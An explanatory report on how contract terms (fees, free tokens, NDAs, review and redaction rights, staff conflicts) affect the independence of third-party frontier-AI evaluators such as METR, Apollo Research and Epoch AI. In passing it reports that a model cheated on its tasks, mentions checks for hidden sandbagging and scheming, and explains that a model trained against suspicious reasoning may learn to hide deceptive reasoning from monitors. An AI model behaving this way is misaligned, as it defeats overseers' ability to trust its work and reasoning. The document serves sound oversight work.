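# Contract terms that determine whether third-party AI evaluators are independent

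## What is a third-party evaluator, and why does its contract matter?

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety claims. This work matters most for "frontier" models, the most capable ones, because until a model is released, the company that builds it (such as OpenAI or Anthropic) holds nearly all the evidence about what it can do. An outsider can see that evidence only if the company agrees. The contract between them determines who pays, which version of the model the evaluator may use and for how long, and what the evaluator may tell the public afterwards.

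*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the agreements between developers and evaluators as bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. It adds that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. Several of the paper's co-authors work at METR or Apollo Research, two of the best-known evaluators, so this description comes partly from the evaluators' side. *Audit Cards* (2025), which surveyed 28 earlier works on AI evaluation, proposes that evaluators publish, along with their results, who they are, what access they had and what review their work went through.

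### How a test result becomes a threshold determination

Evaluators increasingly check a developer against its own safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities or risks to required safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas (biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each, "High" and "Critical". In the biological and chemical area, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. It is Critical if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The framework requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys a High model, and while OpenAI is still developing a Critical one.

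A threshold determination is the developer's formal judgement that a model has or has not reached such a level. Test scores inform this judgement but do not determine it. OpenAI's staff run evaluations that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends what safeguards the model requires. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

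Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft a risk report, a published argument about how much risk the company's models pose. The report also covers whether the models have crossed the policy's thresholds. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. The board and an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only when Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose much of the risk anyway.

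Some of the thresholds depend heavily on judgement. Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost. It would also do so if it observed or expected the rate of AI progress to double, and automation could plausibly account for much of that doubling. No single test measures either condition. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but conceded that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

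A company that determines its own model may have a dangerous capability takes on heavy burdens. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model then in development, might have Critical cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required its strictest security for work involving Astra and monitoring whenever the model used tools. OpenAI estimates the monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. Many research workloads were paused until staff could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed the designation, the company's first at that level. OpenAI made this decision against its own short-term interest. But under this arrangement, the company that would face the restrictions and delays still judges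 the evidence, which can often support either conclusion.

An outside check is meant to correct for this. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason for it. Brundage and colleagues add that many safety details are legitimately confidential, and that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding. Risk reports do not remove that difficulty. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes them as a gain in transparency but observes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. An evaluator with access to the underlying material can examine it on the public's behalf, but the public benefits only if the evaluator can report what it found.

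### METR and Apollo Research

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves, to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. METR also prototyped the idea of tying safeguards to measured capabilities, which many developers have since used as a basis for their safety frameworks, so it has helped shape the standards as well as carrying out evaluations.

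Apollo Research, founded in 2023, focuses on what it calls scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue goals that their developers did not intend. It tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024 and, according to its *About Apollo*, ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025. It generally asks its clients to pay a market rate. In January 2026, Apollo announced its conversion from a nonprofit project into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission that can take outside investment (Apollo Research, 2026). It is also building a commercial tool for monitoring AI agents.

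### Kinds of engagement

The most familiar engagement is a test of a model before release. The evaluator receives a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from one point in its training, runs its own tasks on it and reports how the model performed. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* includes a June 2026 evaluation report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a September report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

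An evaluator may instead review a developer's risk report, possibly without ever running the model. It reads the developer's argument, usually in a fuller version than the public gets, and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR published five such reviews of Anthropic's reports between October 2025 and November 2026. OpenAI has used something similar where outsiders could not realistically repeat the experiments. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it estimated the worst an attacker could do by retraining the model for harmful purposes, and asked outside assessors to criticise the method. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes an evaluation, which is a particular test or measurement, from an assessment, which is a broader judgement that may also draw on documents, interviews and a review of how the company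 works.

The broadest assessments cover a whole company. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned to periodically assess loss-of-control risk for each developer "as an entity" and combine the results into a picture of the industry. Assessing companies rather than individual models makes sense because a developer can run a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

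Incident investigations start after something has gone wrong, and the evaluator depends on the developer for records of what its AI agents did. A 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face strengthened the case for working inside the developer. Apollo Research argued that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. It called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company with access close to an employee's. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, the company has begun such work with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

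An evaluator can also work without an agreement with the developer. Of the fifteen evaluation reports on METR's list, twelve are labeled "Partnership" and three "No company involvement". Those three cover models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes the Qwen family), and METR tested the models after release. Neither company had a contractual right to delay the results. But an evaluator working this way starts after the release decision and sees only what the public can see. It learns nothing about unreleased models or the company's internal safeguards, and threshold determinations often depend on that information. Deeper access requires the developer's consent, which comes with conditions.

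### Four parts of independence

An evaluator's independence involves at least four separate properties, and a contract can grant one while withholding another.

Financial independence concerns whether the evaluator's income depends on the developer's goodwill. Editorial independence concerns who has the last word on the published text. Redaction removes particular confidential information, while editorial control is the power to change or block the evaluator's conclusions. Control of access covers which model version and internal documents the evaluator may use, and for how long (the access window). The fourth part is the freedom to end the relationship. An evaluator has some leverage if it can resign and explain why, but the developer has more if it can drop the evaluator before publication without anyone outside learning of it.

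Whether an evaluator is paid is a poor guide to the other terms of its contract, although payment attracts the most suspicion. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. The testers sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal specified information without permission. Results from unreleased models count as OpenAI's confidential information, and one excerpt requires the tester to get the company's written approval before publishing. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, and some decline.

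An evaluator could turn down payment and still sign that clause. Suppose it then tests an unreleased checkpoint and concludes that the model has reached High in cybersecurity, but OpenAI has determined that it has not. The evaluator cannot publish its conclusion without OpenAI's written approval, even though no fee influenced its judgement.

A second evaluator might charge a full fee, fixed in advance regardless of its findings. Its contract would copy the language in Anthropic's policy for external reviewers of risk reports. Those reviewers must not disclose confidential information, but Anthropic does not otherwise restrict what they publish, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct. The developer would be paying this evaluator, but the evaluator could publish its disagreement without the developer's permission.

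Real cases are less stark. OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' work for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR and Apollo have both published work after this review. But the clause in the excerpt does not limit OpenAI to those two grounds, so an evaluator with an unwelcome finding would be relying on the company's practice rather than a right to publish. Anthropic's wording is more generous, but it is part of a voluntary policy that the company can revise. The policy requires a full external review only when a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information important to judging the risk, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

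### The 2023 pilots

The earliest engagements show that the public's impression of an outside evaluation could differ from its terms. In 2023 ARC Evals tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release. *ARC Evals new report*, a post from that year, refers to "public partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their AI systems". Some readers came to think of the organisation as an auditor, and in 2024, by then renamed METR, it published a correction, *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*.

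METR described its work on GPT-4 and Claude as an informal pilot of what an audit might involve, or a research collaboration. It wrote that nobody should regard the work as an audit, and that the work had not provided meaningful oversight. METR did all of it under NDA, with neither the right nor the responsibility to disclose its findings to anyone outside the labs. There was no formal expectation that the findings would inform a decision to deploy.

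The team's access was also inadequate. OpenAI gave it several early versions of GPT-4 but not the ability to fine-tune them, which means training them further on tasks the team chose. Fine-tuning matters because a model that fails a task may succeed after a little extra training. The team also didn't have the version that OpenAI eventually released. That version could handle longer texts and solved some problems better, and these improvements were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. In its system card, the developer's own report on a model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement of the launched model would require the team to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

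So even with a waiver of the NDA, the team could have described what it saw in the early versions but would have had no sound basis for contradicting OpenAI about the model that people were using. There was also no threshold determination to contradict, because no company had published a safety framework until Anthropic did in September 2023. METR's list of evaluations marks these pilots "Partnership", the same label it gives to its 2026 work with OpenAI and Anthropic. Readers can tell from this label that an agreement existed, but not what it allowed.

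A more useful test is whether the evaluator could publish a finding that the developer's determination is wrong, with reasons, without anyone's permission. The 2023 pilots fail this test. It concerns disagreement because a developer has little reason to obstruct a report that supports it, so a series of approved publications is little evidence of how a critical one would be treated. The test includes reasons because an evaluator that may announce its dissent but must keep all the evidence confidential leaves the public with one organisation's word against another's.

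A contract can pass this test and still let the developer read a draft, correct errors and ask for the removal of real secrets. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles for outside assessors OpenAI set out in September 2026 would give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. Whether such provisions give the developer a veto depends on what the contract allows the evaluator to do when the time runs out or when it refuses a request.

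## Who pays the evaluators, and in what form?

An evaluator with a clear right to publish might still soften a report to avoid losing something the developer provides, such as fees. Developers also give evaluators free use of models, equipment and office space, and they hire evaluators' staff. METR refuses cash from AI companies, while Apollo Research asks for it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and builds benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do), gets most of its funding from donations but also does paid work for developers.

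### METR: donations and free tokens

METR's cash comes almost entirely from donors. Its first institutional-scale funding came in 2024 through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that the initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research organisation RAND to develop evaluations for dangerous capabilities, with about $17 million of it for work at METR. An August 2026 entry in METR's *Updates* reports around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, which will fund risk assessments and incident investigations, among other projects.

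METR's named supporters include foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and The Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several pooled funds, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks.

METR turns down personal gifts from the developers' staff as well as company money. METR's *Why donate?* rules out donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" matter because wealthy people often give through a charitable fund, which then becomes the formal donor. As worded, the ban does not extend to people who invest in AI companies or who used to work at them. In an undated METR fundraising post, apparently older than the ban, founder Beth Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual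 lab employees. The conditions she mentioned were that senior decision-makers could not give and that such gifts had to stay below half of METR's funding.

Barnes also wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and gave free model access as an example. Labs provided it for evaluations, and several also provided it for METR's other research when no evaluation was under way. METR still uses what it calls "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write, and AI companies generally charge by the token.

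In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that an organisation cannot call itself independent if it refuses cash but accepts tokens, because tokens are the labs' main product. Gyges thinks METR could resell its tokens for many millions of dollars, but is sure it never would.

How much this objection matters depends on what METR uses the tokens for. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, and if METR paid for those tokens, its donors would be paying the developer whose work METR is checking. Free tokens for METR's own research and engineering are different, because they save METR money it would otherwise spend, and a developer that disliked a report could stop supplying them. METR does not put a dollar value on the tokens or say how they divide between the two uses, so outsiders cannot tell how large the subsidy is. METR could remove most of the problem by paying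 the ordinary price for everything except evaluations, and it can probably afford this better after its 2026 fundraising.

Developers also provide evaluators with support other than money. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace to examine its AI systems from inside, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Developers have good security reasons to keep confidential material on their own machines, so this is hard to count as a gift to METR, but it makes the evaluator's daily work depend on the developer's cooperation.

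### Conflicts among METR's staff

A developer can influence individual evaluators even if their employer takes no money from it. METR's general rule is to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its assessments. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the test in METR's policy. METR writes down the full details of any potential conflicts among the staff working on an assessment, and how those staff contributed. It then considers whether a reasonable outsider who read all this would trust the assessment materially less. The test is demanding if METR applies it honestly, but METR itself judges how the outsider would react.

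Personal relationships are a particular difficulty. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR added that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, and concludes that METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic under such rules. That conclusion depends on Gyges's own account of METR's social circle, because the disclosure shows only that the ties exist and that METR thought readers should know about them.

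METR helped develop AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Its checklist covers whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this item leaves out recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. In a METR assessment of Anthropic published in November 2026, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still correctly answer "No". Another METR researcher had left OpenAI before working on a report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not include that recent employment.

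The first of these cases is less damning than it sounds, because METR disclosed the job talks in its own assessment, which is Bak-Coleman's source. But readers still have to guess whether the prospect of a job affected the evaluator's judgement. Taking the person off the assessment would have removed that doubt. Bak-Coleman also shows that other fields consider older competing interests. The scientific journal *PNAS*, for example, treats them as relevant if they occurred within the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

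Strict rules on moving between labs and evaluators would make it harder for evaluators to hire. Barnes explained that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier labs, because the labs' safety arguments increasingly depend on the details of how they train their models. Good candidates will therefore often have worked at a lab or have an offer from one. A long ban on recent lab employees would exclude some of the people best able to find a flaw in a developer's argument. Requiring staff to leave an assessment as soon as job discussions begin would limit hiring much less. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", a term that commonly means a required wait before someone moves between a developer and an evaluator.

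### Apollo Research: fees, investors and a product

Apollo Research thinks the parties that commission evaluations should pay for them. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) presents fair compensation as part of building an evaluation industry modelled on larger, established ones. Apollo treats its market-rate fees as an interim arrangement until the field reaches a state in which "other mechanisms may be promising".

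Apollo refuses work if its pay would depend on the outcome or if the work would misrepresent its research. Outside its evaluation contracts, it does not accept grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. This prevents a developer from covering Apollo's rent and salaries through a general donation. Apollo also recuses anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from that organisation's evaluation. At least for shareholdings, this is stricter than disclosure, which METR allows when it cannot mitigate a conflict. Apollo's published recusal rule does not mention friendships or job offers.

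Some developers have probably paid Apollo, but Apollo does not name any paying client in its norms. It has assessed several OpenAI models, and its policy is consistent with OpenAI's offer to pay every assessor. But OpenAI does not identify the assessors who accept payment, and neither company gives an amount.

Apollo Research's conversion to a public benefit corporation in January 2026 added new interests. Apollo said that demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It raised an oversubscribed seed round led by the venture firm 50Y, with other investors including Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Philanthropic funding still covers part of its governance and research work. A separate product team builds tools for monitoring AI agents, starting with coding agents, and the company's website now advertises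 one called Watcher (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

Apollo's first target customers are companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, including some whose models it evaluates. Its conflict-of-interest norms, written two months before the conversion, bar grants and investments from companies it evaluates but do not mention product sales. A developer could therefore become a major customer for Apollo's monitoring tools while Apollo was deciding whether that developer's own monitoring was adequate. No evidence has emerged that this has affected a report. Apollo plans to sell to a broader market later, which would make it less dependent on any one developer. Until then, its investors have a reason to want Apollo to have good relations with the companies it assesses.

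Apollo reserves some board seats for directors who are independent of both the company and its funders. These "mission directors" have a special mandate to put Apollo's mission above other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Mission directors hold one of three seats now and will hold two of six if the board grows to that size. They can object to a compromising contract, but they cannot outvote the other directors. In its announcement, Apollo does not give them a veto, but it promises further governance mechanisms.

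Investment can also connect an evaluator to a developer's competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, in April 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, a company with an interest in OpenAI's failures partly owns one of OpenAI's evaluators. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not bar the arrangement on that ground alone. He prefers the approach of two American heart associations, whose guideline panels let a member with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Evaluators are usually suspected of being too lenient, but here the suspicion would fall on harsh findings about OpenAI, so even a valid criticism could lose credibility.

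### What OpenAI offers its assessors

OpenAI says it can compensate third-party evaluators by paying them directly, subsidizing the cost of using its models (for example, through credits), or both. It also says that payment never depends on the results.

That last commitment rules out the crudest abuse, in which an evaluator gets its fee only if the model passes, but the hope of more work can still influence the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator earns $500,000 a year from one developer and expects a critical report to cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%. Its current fee is safe whatever it finds, but publishing the criticism would reduce next year's expected income by $200,000 (40% of $500,000). A multi-year contract that the developer could not easily cancel would reduce this loss.

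OpenAI's published contract excerpts define confidential information to include "the terms and conditions of this Agreement". An evaluator bound by that wording would need permission to tell readers how much OpenAI was paying it, or on what terms. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual agreements may differ. Its recent practice has been more open. For the four-month pilot that began in November 2026, OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research could publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. If "conditions" includes payment, Apollo could tell readers how OpenAI compensates it.

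### FrontierMath and the late disclosure

A confidentiality term covering funding has already caused trouble once. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original, very difficult mathematics problems, many written for it by professional mathematicians. Epoch did not mention at the time that OpenAI had paid for the work. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, far above any earlier model. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper.

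Some of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI also had access to a large part of the problems and their solutions, although Epoch said there was a verbal agreement not to use them for training.

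Epoch had a good reputation, yet it agreed to a contract term that barred it from telling contributors and readers about OpenAI's funding and access. Had contributors known about the funding, they could have decided whether to write problems for the benchmark. Readers of the o3 announcement could have allowed for OpenAI's access when judging o3's score, although the episode did not show that the score was wrong.

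Epoch AI now discloses much more. Its *Funders* lists OpenAI's support for FrontierMath and two OpenAI projects from 2026, an audit of the benchmark's data and a tool for checking answers to open problems. It also lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, and a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic. Epoch has committed to disclosing research sponsorship and data-access agreements, which covers both parts of the FrontierMath problem. When choosing partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable.

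Epoch gives dollar amounts for most of its donations but not for its work for companies, and it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Readers can therefore see that OpenAI is a repeat client but not how much income Epoch would lose if OpenAI left. Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, reasoning that the gains would come when its work matters most.

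The published positions of METR, Apollo and Epoch compare as follows.

| | METR | Apollo Research | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from developers | None | Generally requests a market rate, never contingent on the outcome | Aims to charge at least what industry consultants charge |
| Credits and free access | "Significant" free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering | Norms do not mention credits | Lists no credits from developers |
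| Investors | None (nonprofit) | Seed round led by 50Y; refuses investment from organisations it evaluates | None (nonprofit), but holds some AI stocks itself |
| Products or services sold to developers | None listed | Evaluations, and tools for monitoring AI agents | Benchmark work and model evaluations |
| Staff conflicts | Mitigates where possible and discloses the rest | Recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation | *Funders* gives no rule for staff |

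### Should developers pay?

The main argument against payment is that it makes the evaluator dependent on the company it is supposed to judge. This is a bigger danger in AI than in most industries because so few companies build frontier models. An evaluator that relies on fees may be unable to replace a client it loses.

Refusing fees removes only part of an evaluator's dependence on the company it assesses. Bak-Coleman gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who is funded by a charity and takes no fee from the company he is assessing. During the assessment, the company offers him a job at four times his salary. He worries that a critical report would lose him the job and any future invitation to evaluate the company, so he writes a favourable one. METR's policy of refusing cash would not have prevented this, because METR also hires from the same talent pool as the labs and needs developers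 to invite it back.

Supporters of payment argue that evaluators need to grow. Embedded work is especially labour-intensive. Apollo is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months, or two person-years of work. Gyges reports that METR has about 35 employees and considers this far too few to check a company of Anthropic's size. If METR put six people into each of the five companies with which it has piloted risk assessments (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon), it would need 30 of those employees. Charging developers for this work is appealing because they create the need for it and can easily afford it.

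METR's fundraising weakens the claim that donations cannot pay for growth. METR has $71 million in commitments, or about $2 million for each of its 35 employees, although the money may have to last several years. But it is the best-known organisation in the field, and others may find it harder to attract donors. Without fees, those organisations may have to do less work.

Staff pay also affects an evaluator's independence. Barnes wrote that fundraising constrained METR's hiring, given the "skyrocketing" compensation at AI companies. METR's *Careers* now describes its base pay as competitive with top AI labs, so Gyges's picture of embedded staff working among friends at Anthropic on nonprofit salaries is out of date, at least for base pay. But base pay excludes company shares, which can be worth far more than the salary at a fast-growing lab. An evaluator with too little money loses its best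 people to the companies it assesses, and staff who expect to move there may be reluctant to offend a future employer. Higher pay therefore protects independence to some degree, even if part of the money comes from developers.

The remaining argument for payment is that donors have interests too. Bak-Coleman describes a general pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support organisations presenting themselves as independent evaluators. He suggests imagining the same structure with BP and Shell as the companies. He thinks that passing the money through a nonprofit does not make the evaluator independent, however honest the people involved are.

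Gyges applies this to METR because of its ties to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to Gyges, Coefficient Giving's main backers are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving once funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. METR appears to have mostly ended that relationship, but Gyges reports that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects there was an understanding that the money would reach METR, but concedes that there is no proof.

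Even if every link in this chain is accurate, the connection is weaker than the one between an evaluator and a paying client. A developer that pays for an assessment usually sees the draft and decides whether to commission another. A donor with shares in the developer would benefit from a favourable report, but has no comparable role in producing it and may learn the findings only when everyone else does. Donors can also push evaluators towards unfavourable findings. Many give because they fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, and they may be more impressed by alarming results than by reassuring ones.

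Donor influence is most worrying when one donor provides nearly all the money. METR names more than a dozen supporters, which offers some protection, though the size of each contribution matters more than the number of supporters. Epoch's funding is much more concentrated. Coefficient Giving accounts for about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in donations for which Epoch publishes an amount, including a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. Losing OpenAI as a client would probably hurt Epoch far less than losing Coefficient Giving as a donor. Some income from paying clients could make an organisation in that position more independent, provided that no client became as important as the donor.

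If developers paid into a pooled fund and someone else chose the evaluators, developers would still fund the evaluations, but evaluators would be less tied to any particular client. This might be one of the "other mechanisms" Apollo has in mind. Each developer would still control the free tokens, access to unreleased models and job offers it provides.

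## What may an evaluator publish, and what can the developer remove?

Regardless of how an evaluator is funded, the developer usually reads its findings before the public does and often has some power to change them. Developers and evaluators both call this step "review", which can mean anything from a check for factual errors to a veto.

### From confidential access to a public report

Once the evaluator has signed the NDA, the developer can share confidential material, such as an unreleased checkpoint or the model's chain of thought. The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, and it is often hidden from ordinary users.

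The evaluator runs its tests and reports privately to the developer. For OpenAI's GPT-5, METR delivered an interim report on August 1, 2025, six days before it published its evaluation. A private report can help even if it is never published, because the developer may fix a problem or delay a release.

The developer's staff then read a draft of the public version. OpenAI's communications and legal teams did this when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The choice of staff matters because a security engineer will mostly look for secrets, while a communications team also has reason to care how the report makes the company look.

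The developer then asks for changes, and the evaluator can agree, offer vaguer wording or refuse, depending on its contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes four possible outcomes: the public may learn nothing, learn only that an assessment took place, get a summary of the findings, or get a detailed report with the evidence. The paper recommends detailed reports at least every quarter for evaluators who work inside a developer.

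### The five powers of review

Suppose an evaluator's draft concludes that a model has reached High in cybersecurity because the model broke into 14 of 20 test networks, but the developer has determined that the model is below High. The developer's right to "review" the draft could include any of five powers.

| Power | What the developer might do | Could this suppress the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
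| Correcting facts | Show that one of the 14 break-ins was a logging error | Only if the developer decides what counts as an error |
| Protecting security or trade secrets | Remove the description of how the attacks worked | Only if "secret" is defined broadly enough to cover the result |
| Commenting on tone | Ask for "has reached High" to become "may have reached High" | No, but it can weaken the conclusion if the evaluator agrees |
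| Approving the text | Withhold its consent, or take months to answer | Yes |
| Blocking | Forbid the evaluator to publish the conclusion, or the whole report | Yes |

If the contract lets the developer decide which statements are accurate, the developer can treat the evaluator's conclusion about a threshold as an error because the company has officially determined otherwise. This is possible because a threshold determination is a judgement about what is true. A careful evaluator will still welcome factual corrections. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a limited time to point out errors and leave the evaluator in charge of the text.

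Redaction can remove the reasons for a conclusion while leaving the conclusion in the report. Under a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which Charnock and colleagues describe, a developer could redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. However, an unfavourable finding can also be commercially sensitive, as news that a model is too dangerous to sell would be, and a company will rarely admit that it wants something removed only because it is embarrassing. The protection therefore depends on who settles disputes about redactions. Some redaction rights are much wider than those Amodei proposes. In the Hugging Face inquiry, for example, OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the engagement's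 scope and terms.

Comments on tone give the developer no formal power, but readers are unlikely to notice their effect. Readers can see that a paragraph has been blacked out, but they can't tell that "has reached" was changed to "may have reached". An evaluator that hopes to be invited back might accept several such changes because each seems trivial.

If the contract gives the developer a right of approval, the developer can stop publication by not responding, whereas under a right to block, the evaluator can publish unless the developer objects. A developer with a right of approval therefore never has to defend a refusal, and the model may have been on sale for months before the developer consents.

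### OpenAI's "confidentiality and accuracy review"

OpenAI says it uses three of these powers: correcting facts, protecting confidential information and approving the text. Published excerpts from its contracts show that what an evaluator may publish can depend heavily on how the contract defines confidential information.

That definition covers an evaluator's results from non-public models, so its conclusions about such a model are confidential. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the evaluator's proposed publication date, and the term covers individual "versions and snapshots". If an evaluator tested the exact version OpenAI later released, that version would stop being non-public at launch, but results from an earlier checkpoint that OpenAI never released would remain confidential.

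The excerpts also differ, apparently because they come from different kinds of agreement. The clause requiring OpenAI's written approval applies to every publication, but another excerpt lets researchers publish noncommercial work without approval, to the extent that the work relies on a publicly available version. That excerpt also ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. Disclosure after two years comes too late to help anyone decide whether to trust a newly released model, but it does allow a historical record.

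An evaluator working under the more generous wording can partly get around a refusal by waiting for the release, repeating its tests on the public version and publishing those results. This works well for findings about what the model can do in ordinary use, but badly for a threshold determination that depends on the model's behaviour without safeguards, its hidden reasoning or the company's internal records, because the public version reveals none of these.

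### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

On August 7, 2025, METR published its evaluation of whether GPT-5, or models slightly more capable than it, posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls the work a big step forward in assessing that risk. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming to hide its abilities. The review also found many cases of the model cheating on its tasks.

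METR disclosed its NDA and OpenAI's review in a "Note on independence" and its footnote, and said the redactions had not affected its conclusions or tone. It did not list what it had removed, but Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later did in a comment on the forum LessWrong. METR had removed further details and the specific language of an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report of August 1.

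None of the redactions appears to hide a finding. A company can have commercial reasons to keep long stretches of a model's reasoning private, since competitors might learn from them. But two of the redactions limited what readers could check. The background to the interim report might have helped readers see whether METR's view changed between August 1 and August 7. Without it, they have to trust METR's statement that the review did not change its conclusions. Sato's list is also short and general, and METR volunteered it in a comment that most readers of the evaluation would never see.

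METR's assurance also covered only its conclusions. A developer could remove the evidence for every conclusion, and the evaluator could still truthfully say that its conclusions had not changed. Readers therefore also need to know whether enough evidence remains for them to judge the reasoning. Sato considered OpenAI's review reasonable for this kind of report, which METR did not intend as "a robust formal oversight artifact".

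### The assurance checklist

The checklist dealt with a basic weakness of testing a model from outside. An evaluator can observe the model's behaviour, but interpreting it depends on facts that only the developer knows. For example, a chain of thought that shows no sign of deception is reassuring if the developer never trained the model to make its reasoning look good. If the developer penalised suspicious reasoning during training, the model may simply have learned to leave it out, and the lack of suspicious reasoning would be much weaker evidence that the model is not deceptive.

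METR therefore asked OpenAI its own questions. The answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading. Without such answers, an evaluator must either assume the best about the model's training or attach so many caveats that readers learn very little from its report.

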